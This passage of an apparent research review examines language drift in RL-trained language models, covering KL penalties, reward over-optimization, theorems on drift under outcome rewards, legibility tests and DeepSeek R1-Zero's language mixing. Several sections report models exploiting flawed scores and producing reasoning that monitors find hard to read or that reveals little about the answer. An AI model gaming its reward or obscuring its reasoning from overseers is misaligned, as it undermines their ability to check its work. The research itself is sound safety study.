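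On both word lists, the penalized model earned full reward while moving less than a tenth as far as the unpenalized model. The unpenalized model's other 60 nats or so of movement earned no extra reward. The score gave "data of data of data" and a normal sentence about data the same 1. Since training reinforces the whole of a successful text, "data" became likely at every position, and a model like that rarely fails to earn the reward. In the sentiment runs, repetition did raise success by a few points, so the drift there came partly from a faulty score that favored repetition and partly from the score's failure to distinguish repetition from normal text.

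This weakens the objection about exploitable scores. That objection fits Ziegler and colleagues' gibberish, where stranger text could keep scoring higher, but it fits the word-list runs badly, because a KL penalty helped and a better list would not have.

### Scores that do not depend on wording

The translation game is close to a pure case of a silent score, because the second network adapts to whatever English the first one writes. In the Transformer version by Noukhovitch and colleagues, we can again ask how much of the drift the task needed:

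| Training of the network that writes English | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Task reward only | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| Task reward and KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| Task reward and supervised translation data | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Training the first network on the reward raised the German score by 2.4 points and lowered the English score by 6.7. Elastic Reset kept 2.1 of those 2.4 points without lowering the English score, so at most 0.3 points of the German gain depended on the drift, about the size of the error bars. The English improved at the start of training, as the network adapted to the style of the captions, and only later got worse, so a run stopped early would have shown no drift.

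Why does wording move if the reward is indifferent to it? A small example shows one reason. Suppose a model opens its solution to a math problem with phrase A, with probability p, or with phrase B. Either way it gets the right answer with probability s. Let θ be the log-odds of A, log(p/(1−p)), which training can adjust. The basic policy-gradient rule, as Korbak and colleagues write it, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

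In words, the algorithm samples an output x, works out which change in θ would make x more probable, and moves θ in that direction in proportion to the reward R. For phrase A the derivative of the log-probability is 1−p, and for phrase B it is −p. The expected change is therefore

$$p\,s\,(1-p)+(1-p)\,s\,(-p)=0$$

On average, then, training favors neither phrase, but a real run learns from samples, which can favor one by chance. Suppose p and s are both one half, and a batch has eight solutions, four with each phrase. By luck, three of the A solutions are right and only one of the B solutions is. Training algorithms usually subtract the average reward before the update, so here a right answer counts as +0.5 and a wrong one as −0.5. The three right A solutions and the three wrong B solutions each add 0.25 to the update, while the wrong A solution and the right B solution each subtract 0.25.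 The total is +1, which makes A more probable. The opposite batch was just as likely and would have favored B.

These accidents accumulate as a random walk. If each sample moves θ by a tenth of its contribution, the typical displacement after N samples is about 0.025√N. After 1,600 samples that is 1, enough to move phrase A's probability from 50 percent to about 73 or 27 percent. As the model samples one phrase less often, the steps shrink, so a phrase that has nearly disappeared is slow to return.

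A KL penalty steadily pulls the odds back towards their original values, so the width of the wandering stops growing. In this example, the width is about 0.35 when β is 0.1, which keeps phrase A roughly between 41 and 59 percent. When β is 0.001, the width is at least 3.5, and phrase A can end up anywhere from about 3 to 97 percent. A weak penalty therefore does little to limit drift, even when the drift doesn't increase the reward.

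Chance may not be the main cause, because real runs use large batches and small steps, which average out much of the noise. Associations learned in pretraining can also push the wording in a consistent direction. Suppose that, because of how phrases and methods went together in the pretraining text, solutions that open with phrase A use a careful method 60 percent of the time, and those that open with phrase B use it 40 percent of the time. The rest use a hasty method. The careful method succeeds 80 percent of the time and the hasty one 40 percent, so solutions with phrase A are right 64 percent of the time and those with phrase B 56 percent. Training therefore raises the probability of phrase A, even though the phrase itself doesn't improve the solution. Once the model always uses the careful method, the two phrases succeed equally often and the push stops. Phrase A remains more likely than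 it was before training unless an anchor restores its original probability.

Both mechanisms predict that separate runs of the same model can drift in different directions, because much depends on chance early in training. A score with one obvious flaw would tend to lead every run to exploit that flaw. Sullivan and Koller found some support for drift in different directions. In the two of their models that drifted, copies trained by reinforcement learning from different random seeds followed each other's reasoning less well than copies trained on written solutions did. The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies trained on written solutions all imitated the same text. The result still fits a score that ignores language better than a faulty one, and their reward for correct answers ignores language by design. They also prove that such a reward sets no upper limit on drift.

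### Over-optimization

The objection about extreme training usually rests on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they trained policies against a proxy and checked the gold score during training.

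The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

where a and b are constants fitted to each set-up, and R is zero for the starting policy. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). The gold score falls back to its starting level at d = exp(a/b), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far. The KL divergence there is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues also observed that, without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in line with the steps. If that continues, a run that carries on for 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the best result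 has lost everything it gained.

A developer can push this point further out. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score fell more slowly, and it fell less with proxies trained on more data. The developer can also pause training periodically, collect new judgments of the policy's current output and retrain the proxy. If the constants stay the same in every stage, dividing a run into k stages puts the peak k times as far away.

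The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with a better gold score and gained less from training, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is more evidence that a larger model doesn't better resist a bad score, though they tested only two sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

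Later work has mostly extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that the same formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. So having an explicit reward model to exploit isn't the only cause of the decline. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so size does affect which flaws a model exploits.

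In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. They caution that this might change with other training settings. Elastic Reset, however, improved the trade-off between reward and drift, which shows that two policies with similar rewards can differ a good deal in what they have lost from pretraining.

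These curves show a gap between a proxy and the quality it stands for. When the reward is a correct answer and the checker is reliable, that gap is small, so there is no reason to expect accuracy to peak and then decline. Developers therefore lose their main signal to stop training. The accuracy curve also won't show whether the wording is getting worse, so someone has to measure legibility separately.

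### How heavy was the optimization?

Few of the drifting runs have a full set of reported figures. The table lists the available figures alongside those for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a large reasoning model whose developers published their training settings.

| Run | Training | Outputs sampled | Tokens per output | KL from start | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "charm" | 4,500 batches | 2.3 million | 40 | 80 nats | None |
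| GPT-2, "These These These" | — | 2 million in a standard run | 24 | — | None |
| Summaries, "pls halp" | — | — | A short summary | 250, by the paper's label | Weak |
| Translation game, Transformer | 50,000 updates | — | One caption | — | None |
| R1-Zero | 10,400 steps | 5.3 million | Up to 32,768, later 65,536 | — | β = 0.001 |

R1-Zero sampled only about twice as many outputs as the "charm" run, but each could be hundreds of times longer. The difference in computing between R1-Zero and the runs in which language broke down is even larger. Korbak and colleagues needed about five days on two V100 processors for each run, or 240 processor-hours, while DeepSeek reported about 101,000 processor-hours for R1-Zero on much faster H800s.

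Frontier companies disclose less about their training, but the reinforcement learning they have described is on a larger scale. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had put another order of magnitude of training compute into reinforcement learning. In July 2025, xAI said the reinforcement learning behind Grok 4 was "at pretraining scale". Neither announcement gave the number of samples or a KL distance, so we can't place these models in the table. But the announcements do rule out the idea that the old experiments used more optimization than a commercial developer would.

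The old runs were also extreme in how far they moved per token. Eighty nats over 40 tokens is 2 nats per token, so a typical token in the "charm" text was about seven times as probable as it had been under the original model. A reasoning model that moved 0.02 nats per token would move 200 nats over a 10,000-token chain of thought. Its total distance would be larger, but a typical token would be only about 2 percent more probable than before, and the text might look quite normal. Total KL distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a short output is stranger than a long one. Gao and colleagues give a related warning about comparing training methods by KL, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot and a large one can be irrelevant to the reward.

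### Do current recipes keep the anchor?

The drifting runs also had weak or missing KL penalties, but current practice is closer to this than the objection assumes. In 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published DAPO, an algorithm for training reasoning models that drops the KL penalty. Its developers reasoned that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. Sullivan and Koller used DAPO for their experiments. Mistral also removed the penalty when it trained its Magistral reasoning models in 2025, and some of the 2026 runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* had no effective penalty.

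Other recipes keep the KL penalty but loosen it. ProRL, NVIDIA's 2025 method for unusually long runs, periodically replaces the reference model, from which the penalty measures distance, with a recent copy of the policy. DeepSeek did the same for R1-Zero every 400 steps. Elastic Reset does the reverse by bringing the policy back towards the pretrained model. With an updated reference, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can end up from human text.

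A β of 0.001 is also small. By the formula from the first section, if a whole chain of thought earns a reward of 1, the penalty cancels the reward only at a distance of 1,000 nats, or 0.2 nats per token over 5,000 tokens. Collapse on the scale of "charm", at 2 nats per token, would incur a penalty ten times the reward, so even this small β should prevent it while the reference stays fixed. Clipped grammar or a few words with new meanings could easily stay below 0.2 nats per token. We should therefore expect current recipes to avoid severe collapse but to be much less reliable against mild drift.

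The absence of a KL penalty does not by itself determine how much a model drifts. If Gao and colleagues are right that a penalty works much like early stopping, a short run without one may drift less than a long run with one. In the translation game, the penalty prevented only 1.2 points of the 6.7-point loss in English. Developers also have other ways to limit drift, such as supervised examples and rewards for readable text, and commercial developers may use them heavily without publishing the details.

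The objection that optimization was extreme is thus fair for the runs that ended in gibberish, where a developer would have noticed the problem and stopped. It is much weaker for the milder drift that comes from scores that don't measure language quality, because long training with a weak link to the starting model is increasingly normal for reasoning models. Noukhovitch and colleagues remarked in 2023 that every method they knew of failed over a long enough run, so people stopped training before the drift became catastrophic. Developers who train for longer must give up that safeguard, though they can keep others.

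## Do rewards for correct answers force drift or only permit it?

An outcome reward doesn't depend on wording, so a model can drift while it trains on one. A stronger claim is that the model has to drift, because better answers require stranger text. Developers would then have to choose between top performance and readable reasoning. Sullivan and Koller come close to claiming this. They prove three theorems about language drift, test part of the theory on three small models, and conclude that developers must accept more and more drift for RLVR to keep advancing the frontier. The theorems hold, but they support a much weaker conclusion, mainly because of how the paper defines drift.

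### What the definition counts as drift

For a prompt x, let P be the distribution of human language over pairs of a chain of thought z and an answer y, and let π be the model. The definition is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

LD is the logarithm of how much more probable a reply is for people than for the model, averaged over the replies people might write to a prompt. This divergence puts human language first, whereas the usual KL penalty puts the policy first. As a result, LD is large when people write things that the model no longer would, while the penalty is large when the model writes things that were rare under the reference model.

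Suppose a model imitates human writing perfectly half the time and produces gibberish the other half. Every human reply is still at least half as probable for the model as it is for people, so its drift can't exceed the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 nats. A model that always gives the same clear, correct solution to a problem that people solve in many ways has infinite drift, because it gives every other human reply a probability of zero. Anyone who had to check the reasoning would much prefer the second model.

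LD therefore measures how much of human writing a model would still produce, and legibility is a separate property. Sullivan and Koller borrow the form from research on forgetting and describe LD as the degree to which a model has forgotten how to produce human-like language. It is a reasonable measure of that, but without further argument it can't support claims about whether people will be able to follow a model's reasoning.

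### Outcome rewards set no upper limit

Sullivan and Koller model a reinforcement learning run as a sequence of checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, in which the expected reward never falls. Their theorem about outcome rewards is that, over all such sequences from a given starting model,

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

The proof pairs the least human chain of thought available for each prompt with the best answer. It then constructs a mixed policy that behaves like the starting model with probability 1/(n+1) and otherwise writes the chosen text. The mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model for every n, and its drift grows without limit as n grows.

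Drift grows slowly, by about ln(n+1), because nearly every human reply becomes n+1 times rarer than it was under the starting model. Adding 13.8 nats requires the mixture to produce the chosen text all but one time in a million.

The proof also works if we replace the least human chain of thought with the clearest one a person could write, so drift can go to infinity even when every sentence is easy to read. The theorem covers any sequence in which reward doesn't fall, including sudden jumps to a bizarre policy, even though no training algorithm would make such jumps. It shows that the reward alone doesn't rule out drift, but not how much drift gradient training tends to produce.

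The theorem also leaves out anchors. With a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each text's prior probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by the constant Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at most exp(1/β), so no human reply can become more than exp(1/β) times rarer. This gives

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi^*)\le \mathrm{LD}(\pi_0)+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, the optimal policy has at most 10 nats more drift than the starting model. With β at 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too loose to prevent much drift. An anchor with a fixed reference therefore limits drift in this sense, but current recipes often set the limit very high or remove the anchor.

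### Supervised training sets a limit, but perhaps a distant one

For supervised training, Sullivan and Koller assume that the cross-entropy never rises from one checkpoint to the next. Cross-entropy is the average penalty for giving the training text a low probability. If D is the distribution that the training text comes from, the drift for one prompt splits into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_n)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,D)+\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\ln\frac{D}{\pi_n}\Big]$$

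The distance from human language to the training text is fixed before training starts. The remaining term can't grow without limit, because that would raise the cross-entropy above its starting value. So drift stays below some finite number γ throughout training.

That number may be enormous because it includes the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the training data. If each token of a 100-token text is twice as probable in human language, the ratio for the whole text is 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰. The limit is also a poor guide to readability if the training text is itself odd, for instance because an earlier model wrote it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular supervised run may drift more than a particular reinforcement learning run on the same task.

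### Does a cap on drift cap the reward?

The remaining theorem is the one that seems to show that rewards force drift. For any cap ε on drift, there is a looser cap δ that allows a higher expected reward R:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}R(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}R(\pi)$$

An optimal policy always gives the right answer, so it assigns zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give. This makes its drift infinite. A policy with finite drift is therefore never quite optimal, and mixing in a little of the optimal policy raises its reward.

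A model can satisfy this theorem just by becoming certain of its answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls a starting model with all its wrong outputs removed a "filtered model". If we filter human language this way, everything that remains is something a person might have written, but its drift is still infinite because the human mistakes are gone.

Sullivan and Koller don't establish how steeply the necessary drift rises with reward, and they accept that a practically acceptable reward may need only a minimal amount. For a single problem we can work out the minimum. If people solve it with probability h and the model must solve it with probability s, the smallest possible drift is

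$$\mathrm{LD}_{\min}=h\ln\frac{h}{s}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-s}$$

The policy that achieves this minimum writes just as people do, except that right solutions come up more often and wrong ones less often.

| People solve the problem | Model solves it 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.14 nats | 0.37 nats | 1.06 nats |
| 50% | 1.61 nats | 2.76 nats | 6.21 nats |
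| 1% | 4.50 nats | 6.78 nats | 13.62 nats |

These figures are for whole solutions. Over a 1,000-token solution, the largest averages less than 0.014 nats per token. So the theorem allows almost perfect accuracy with almost no change in the text.

A real network may not be able to move probability from wrong solutions to right ones this neatly. Dymetman argues that when a network can't represent the filtered model, weakening the penalty by lowering β tends to push training towards fewer and fewer correct outputs. The network's solutions would then be less varied, but they could still be in plain language.

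Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, while the chain of thought stays the same. They reply that this would still be language drift, and give the example of a task that people usually get wrong. Human reasoning on such a task mostly leads to wrong answers, so if a model kept writing that reasoning but followed it with right answers, the reasoning could no longer mean what it used to.

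This is a good argument against a model that changes its answers and keeps the faulty reasoning. But the model could write correct reasoning that people rarely or never produce. A new proof may be extremely improbable under human language and still be written in ordinary mathematical English that any specialist can check. LD counts both new ideas and new language, but only new language makes a chain of thought hard to follow.

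The same problem affects one finding that Sullivan and Koller cite in support: a reward for consistent language reduced the performance of DeepSeek's R1 models. The result fits the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain it, since the minimum drift at ordinary levels of accuracy is tiny. If readable text reduces performance in practice, the cause has to be something about how networks learn or reason.

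### Three small models on grade-school math

The experiments compare how well other models can follow a model's reasoning after RLVR and after supervised training. Sullivan and Koller used GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems that includes the one about the dog and its groomer. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They wanted weak models so that an easy data set could stand in for a hard, novel task. After tuning the settings, they ran each method on each model with five random seeds, for 30 runs. Solutions were limited to 256 tokens.

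To measure legibility, they cut each solution at ten points, from the start to nine tenths of the way through. Three other small models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then tried to guess the final answer from each fragment without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. The design follows *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), which points out that earlier work defined legibility inconsistently and often relied on strong judges. Small models avoid the second problem, but they may fail to follow text that a person would find easy.

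The legibility columns below give the area under the curve of the difference between the two methods across the ten cuts. A negative number means the readers followed the supervised model better.

| Model | Accuracy before training (first answer / last answer) | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best checkpoints | Legibility difference, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
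| Llama | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under supervised training, but Qwen did not. The gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, so differences in math ability alone don't explain it.

They also checked that the models were using the text they wrote. When they replaced a solution with one of similar length for a different problem, the original answer became much less probable. Outcome rewards don't guarantee that models use their written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 40 reasoning tasks, and by the end its written reasoning had almost no effect on its answers in 18 of them. If a model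 can do without its chain of thought, odd wording there reveals little about how it solves the task.

The sample solutions suggest that the drift was mild. In one problem, Aaron has 25 jewels and Siobhan has two fewer. A Llama model trained with RLVR wrote "which is 2 - 25 = 23", reversing the subtraction. In another, Lily has 50 friends and Amy has 70. A Gemma model first got Amy's total right, then wrote that Lily had 100 friends, added 20 and reached the correct total of 120. A person can follow both solutions and see what is wrong. A few samples can't show whether these are the start of new conventions or just mistakes by weak models that happened to end in the right answer.

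In a further test, the readers were the other four copies of the same model, trained by the same method from different seeds. The differences were −0.17 for Llama and −0.09 for Gemma, which is the evidence mentioned earlier that separate RLVR runs drift in different directions. For Qwen the difference was +0.56, so the RLVR copies understood each other much better. Accuracy could also explain this pattern, since in all three cases the method that produced more accurate models also produced better readers. But the differences keep the same signs at matched accuracy (−0.15, −0.14 and +0.39), which makes that explanation less likely.

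Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models are small, that GSM8K was the only data set they found that suited both methods and all three models, and that the drift was much milder than the unreadable passages reported from some frontier models. They have not yet tested the theorem about caps in an experiment.

The most important limitation is that Sullivan and Koller report legibility scores for the trained models but not for the same models before training. A gap between RLVR and supervised training could mean that RLVR made the reasoning harder to follow, or that RLVR left it roughly as muddled as before while supervised training taught the models to copy clear solutions. Llama and Gemma solved very few of these problems before training, so their reasoning may well have been poor then too.

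### Evidence that reinforcement learning stays close to the start

There is independent evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions and using software tools. Some versions learned from written answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. They then tested every version on six unrelated benchmarks. Supervised training improved the new skill at the expense of old ones, while reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly unchanged.

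The amount a model forgot depended closely on the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. This divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a toy version with a very small network, and 71 percent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy version to construct supervised labels that would keep the divergence as small as possible. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from ending up close to the original model, which supervised training can also do if it uses suitable examples.

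Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning ends up close to the original model because it learns from the model's own outputs. Suppose a model solves a problem in a familiar way (A) 60 percent of the time, in an unusual way (B) 3 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. Discarding the failures gives the filtered model again, with about 95 percent A and 5 percent B, so A is still 20 times as common. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeatedly filtering the outputs and moving the model towards the result leads to the closest successful policy the model can represent.

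Their appendix notes that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions. A basic gradient step may favor familiar solutions even more strongly. If each of the three outcomes has its own adjustable parameter, the expected gradient for a successful outcome's parameter is that outcome's probability times the failure rate. That is 0.60 × 0.37, or 0.222, for A and 0.03 × 0.37, or 0.011, for B. Training would then increase A's lead over B, and the model would drop unusual solutions in favor of the one it already produced most often.

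Consistent with this tendency, *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) reports that multilingual models trained on math problems in Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian reverted in their chain of thought to the language that had dominated pretraining. Someone who asked a question in Ukrainian would see clear drift, but the model had moved towards its pretrained habits.

Researchers still disagree about why models forget less with reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits training on the model's own outputs, and finds that the KL penalty is not the reason. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of models that learn from a teacher model, finds that the learning rate predicted forgetting best and that which model wrote the training text mattered much less. Shenfeld and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether their law holds at frontier scale.

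Shenfeld and colleagues measure distance from the starting model in RL's Razor, while Sullivan and Koller measure distance from human language on GSM8K, so their results only look contradictory. A weak model that barely changes will still write unclearly, while one that copies clear human solutions may change a lot and become easier to read. Both sets of results could therefore be right even if RLVR caused no drift from the starting model.

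### Can the novelty of a task explain the difference?

Sullivan and Koller offer a different reconciliation. They argue that if a model can solve a task by doing more of what it already does, reinforcement learning will strengthen that behavior and the language will hardly change. If the task is novel, the model has to discover new behavior, and its wording is likely to change too because nothing in the reward keeps it fixed.

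They estimated how novel GSM8K was for each model by using a quirk of base models. Before RLVR, the models kept inventing and solving new problems after answering the one they were given, and the reward counted only the last answer. A model that often got its first answer right could therefore improve a lot just by learning to stop. Adding Qwen's first-answer and last-answer accuracy gives a starting score of about 61 percent, so learning to stop could account for roughly 70 percent of its improvement under RLVR. The same calculation gives about 30 percent for Llama and 20 percent for Gemma.

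The rest of the improvement may not have been new behavior. Llama's combined score rose from 8 to 23 percent, and a model already right 8 percent of the time could reach 23 percent through sharpening. Sullivan and Koller's algorithm also needs some right answers to learn from, which is why they sampled at least 64 solutions per problem. If a model solves a problem 2 percent of the time, 64 samples have a 73 percent chance of including at least one success. An average could hide problems the model never solved before training, and finding them would take many samples per problem.

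Novelty also raises the necessary distance surprisingly little. If we treat all the problems as equally hard, the smallest distance for full success, calculated as for the word-list rewards in the previous section, is 0.5 nats for Qwen, 2.5 for Llama and 3.5 for Gemma. Even a task that a model solves once in a million attempts requires only 13.8 nats for the entire output. RL's Razor predicts that training will find a solution close to this minimum, so a novel task does not by itself explain a large change in wording. For the hypothesis to hold, something else must move the model beyond the minimum. Chance associations between odd wording and successful methods could do this, as could the random wandering described in the previous section if hard tasks take longer to learn.

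Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, the rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, they more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 percent to among the model's three most likely moves, but they also strengthened more wrong moves. These results support the part of the hypothesis that links difficulty to new behavior. However, the models reasoned in chess moves, so they had no ordinary language that could drift.

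Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, found a similar link for forgetting. They suspected that earlier studies had used tasks the models already knew from pretraining, so they chose recent, less familiar ones. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five of these tasks in turn. Its average score on 11 general tests fell from 59.5 to between 50.9 and 53.1 with three standard reinforcement learning methods, and to 44.9 with supervised training. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than supervised training, but the forgetting was no longer small after training on unfamiliar tasks.

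*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measured how well a chain of thought reveals what influenced the answer, a property called monitorability. It often improved early in RLVR and then levelled off or declined. With math training, for example, the score rose by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell 0.04 from its peak. Training on medium problems improved monitorability, while training on very hard ones brought almost no improvement. This is consistent with difficulty being bad for written reasoning, but monitorability is different from legibility, since a chain of thought can be perfectly legible and still reveal nothing about what influenced the answer.

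The direct evidence that novelty causes language drift comes from three models on one data set. The models differ in their pretraining data and in how clearly they reasoned at the start, as well as in how novel the task was for them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* found that trained models wrote legible reasoning when their initial reasoning was clear enough, which could explain Qwen's result without novelty. And if one of the three models was an exception for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-three chance that it would be the one that mostly needed to learn to stop. Using five seeds makes each model's result more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of models.

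Gemma also doesn't fit well with the prediction that models drift more on more novel tasks. By Sullivan and Koller's measure, the task was most novel for Gemma, yet its legibility gap was smaller than Llama's. They explain that Gemma rarely succeeded, so it had little reward to learn from and couldn't change much. That is plausible, but the prediction then becomes that drift is greatest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, where a model has to find something new and succeeds often enough to learn it.

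A better test would be to train one model on tasks of graded difficulty and compare the legibility of its reasoning before and after training. If novelty causes drift, the reasoning should become harder to follow, especially on the harder tasks that the model manages to learn. If RLVR only preserves a weak model's muddled writing, legibility should stay near its starting level however hard the task is.

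## Do openly released reasoning models drift?

Large reasoning models with public weights are better evidence about frontier models than 1-billion-parameter models doing grade-school math. Anyone can run them and read the whole chain of thought, which commercial developers usually hide. The best-known one to drift is R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its successor, R1, also had a reputation for lapsing into gibberish, mostly because of one study that has not held up.

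### What R1-Zero did

R1-Zero is large and extensively pretrained. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both reasoning models. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the usual supervised examples of reasoning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the correct tags. Accuracy on AIME, an American high-school math competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

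DeepSeek found the resulting chains of thought hard to read, and some of them switched between English and Chinese. Training also made ten words associated with checking one's work, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer at step 8,200, and answers got much longer at that point, so part of the surge may come from longer text. "Wait" kept its usual meaning, so its more frequent use is a change of style rather than structural or semantic drift.

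DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to V3-Base having learned mostly from Chinese and English text. Bilingual people often switch languages in notes to themselves, and a model trained on such notes could do the same. If so, R1-Zero still drifted away from the plain English or Chinese that a reader would expect, but it drifted towards a kind of text that people do write, which is closer to sharpening what the model learned in pretraining than to inventing a language.

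### The reward for using one language

For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

The training program added this reward to the others. If a right answer is worth 1, a solution with 5 percent of its words in the wrong language loses 0.05. Mixing languages that much therefore increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

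In practice, the penalty can be much stronger than that because DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, scores answers relative to each other. It samples 16 answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers are right, and 15 are entirely in English while one contains some Chinese. The division cancels out the size of the difference, so the mixed answer gets a score of −3.9 (minus the square root of 15) whether Chinese makes up half its words or half a percent. A single wrong answer among 15 right ones would get the same score. The language reward therefore has a large effect on questions the model reliably solves, even though its nominal size is tiny. On questions where some answers are wrong, correctness dominates again.

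This reward can't detect semantic drift. A model that wrote "punk" for "child", as the translation network described earlier did, would still get the full reward because "punk" is an English word.

To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, the model did about as well on math and slightly worse on coding. This is weak support for Sullivan and Koller's theorem about capping drift, because the drop was slight, appeared in only one of two kinds of task, and was measured in a model about a hundredth the size of R1.

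The same experiment is better evidence about what causes drift. Language consistency steadily worsened during training without the language reward, but stayed stable with it. Both runs started from the same model, so the reward made the difference. That model had already learned from DeepSeek's readable examples, so those examples alone did not prevent the mixing.

R1's full training may have had a larger cost. DeepSeek published scores at each stage:

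| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After reinforcement learning with the language reward | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (math) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

R1 never caught up with R1-Zero on the Chinese math olympiad or the science questions, though it did much better at coding. DeepSeek attributes the drop in the second column to the small number of readable examples. R1 also trained on general conversation and human preferences, so we can't assume that making its text readable caused the remaining gaps. But the gaps are consistent with readability reducing performance more than the 7-billion-parameter experiment suggests.

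### A finding of gibberish

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model QwQ often wrote nonsense phrases, random words and stray foreign characters before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and harder questions produced less legible reasoning. When Jose cut the reasoning off at a set level of illegibility, accuracy fell by 53 percent, which suggested that the models were making some use of the nonsense.

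This looked like what the argument from drift predicts. Large, well-pretrained models had trained on correct answers, and their language had degraded most on hard problems.

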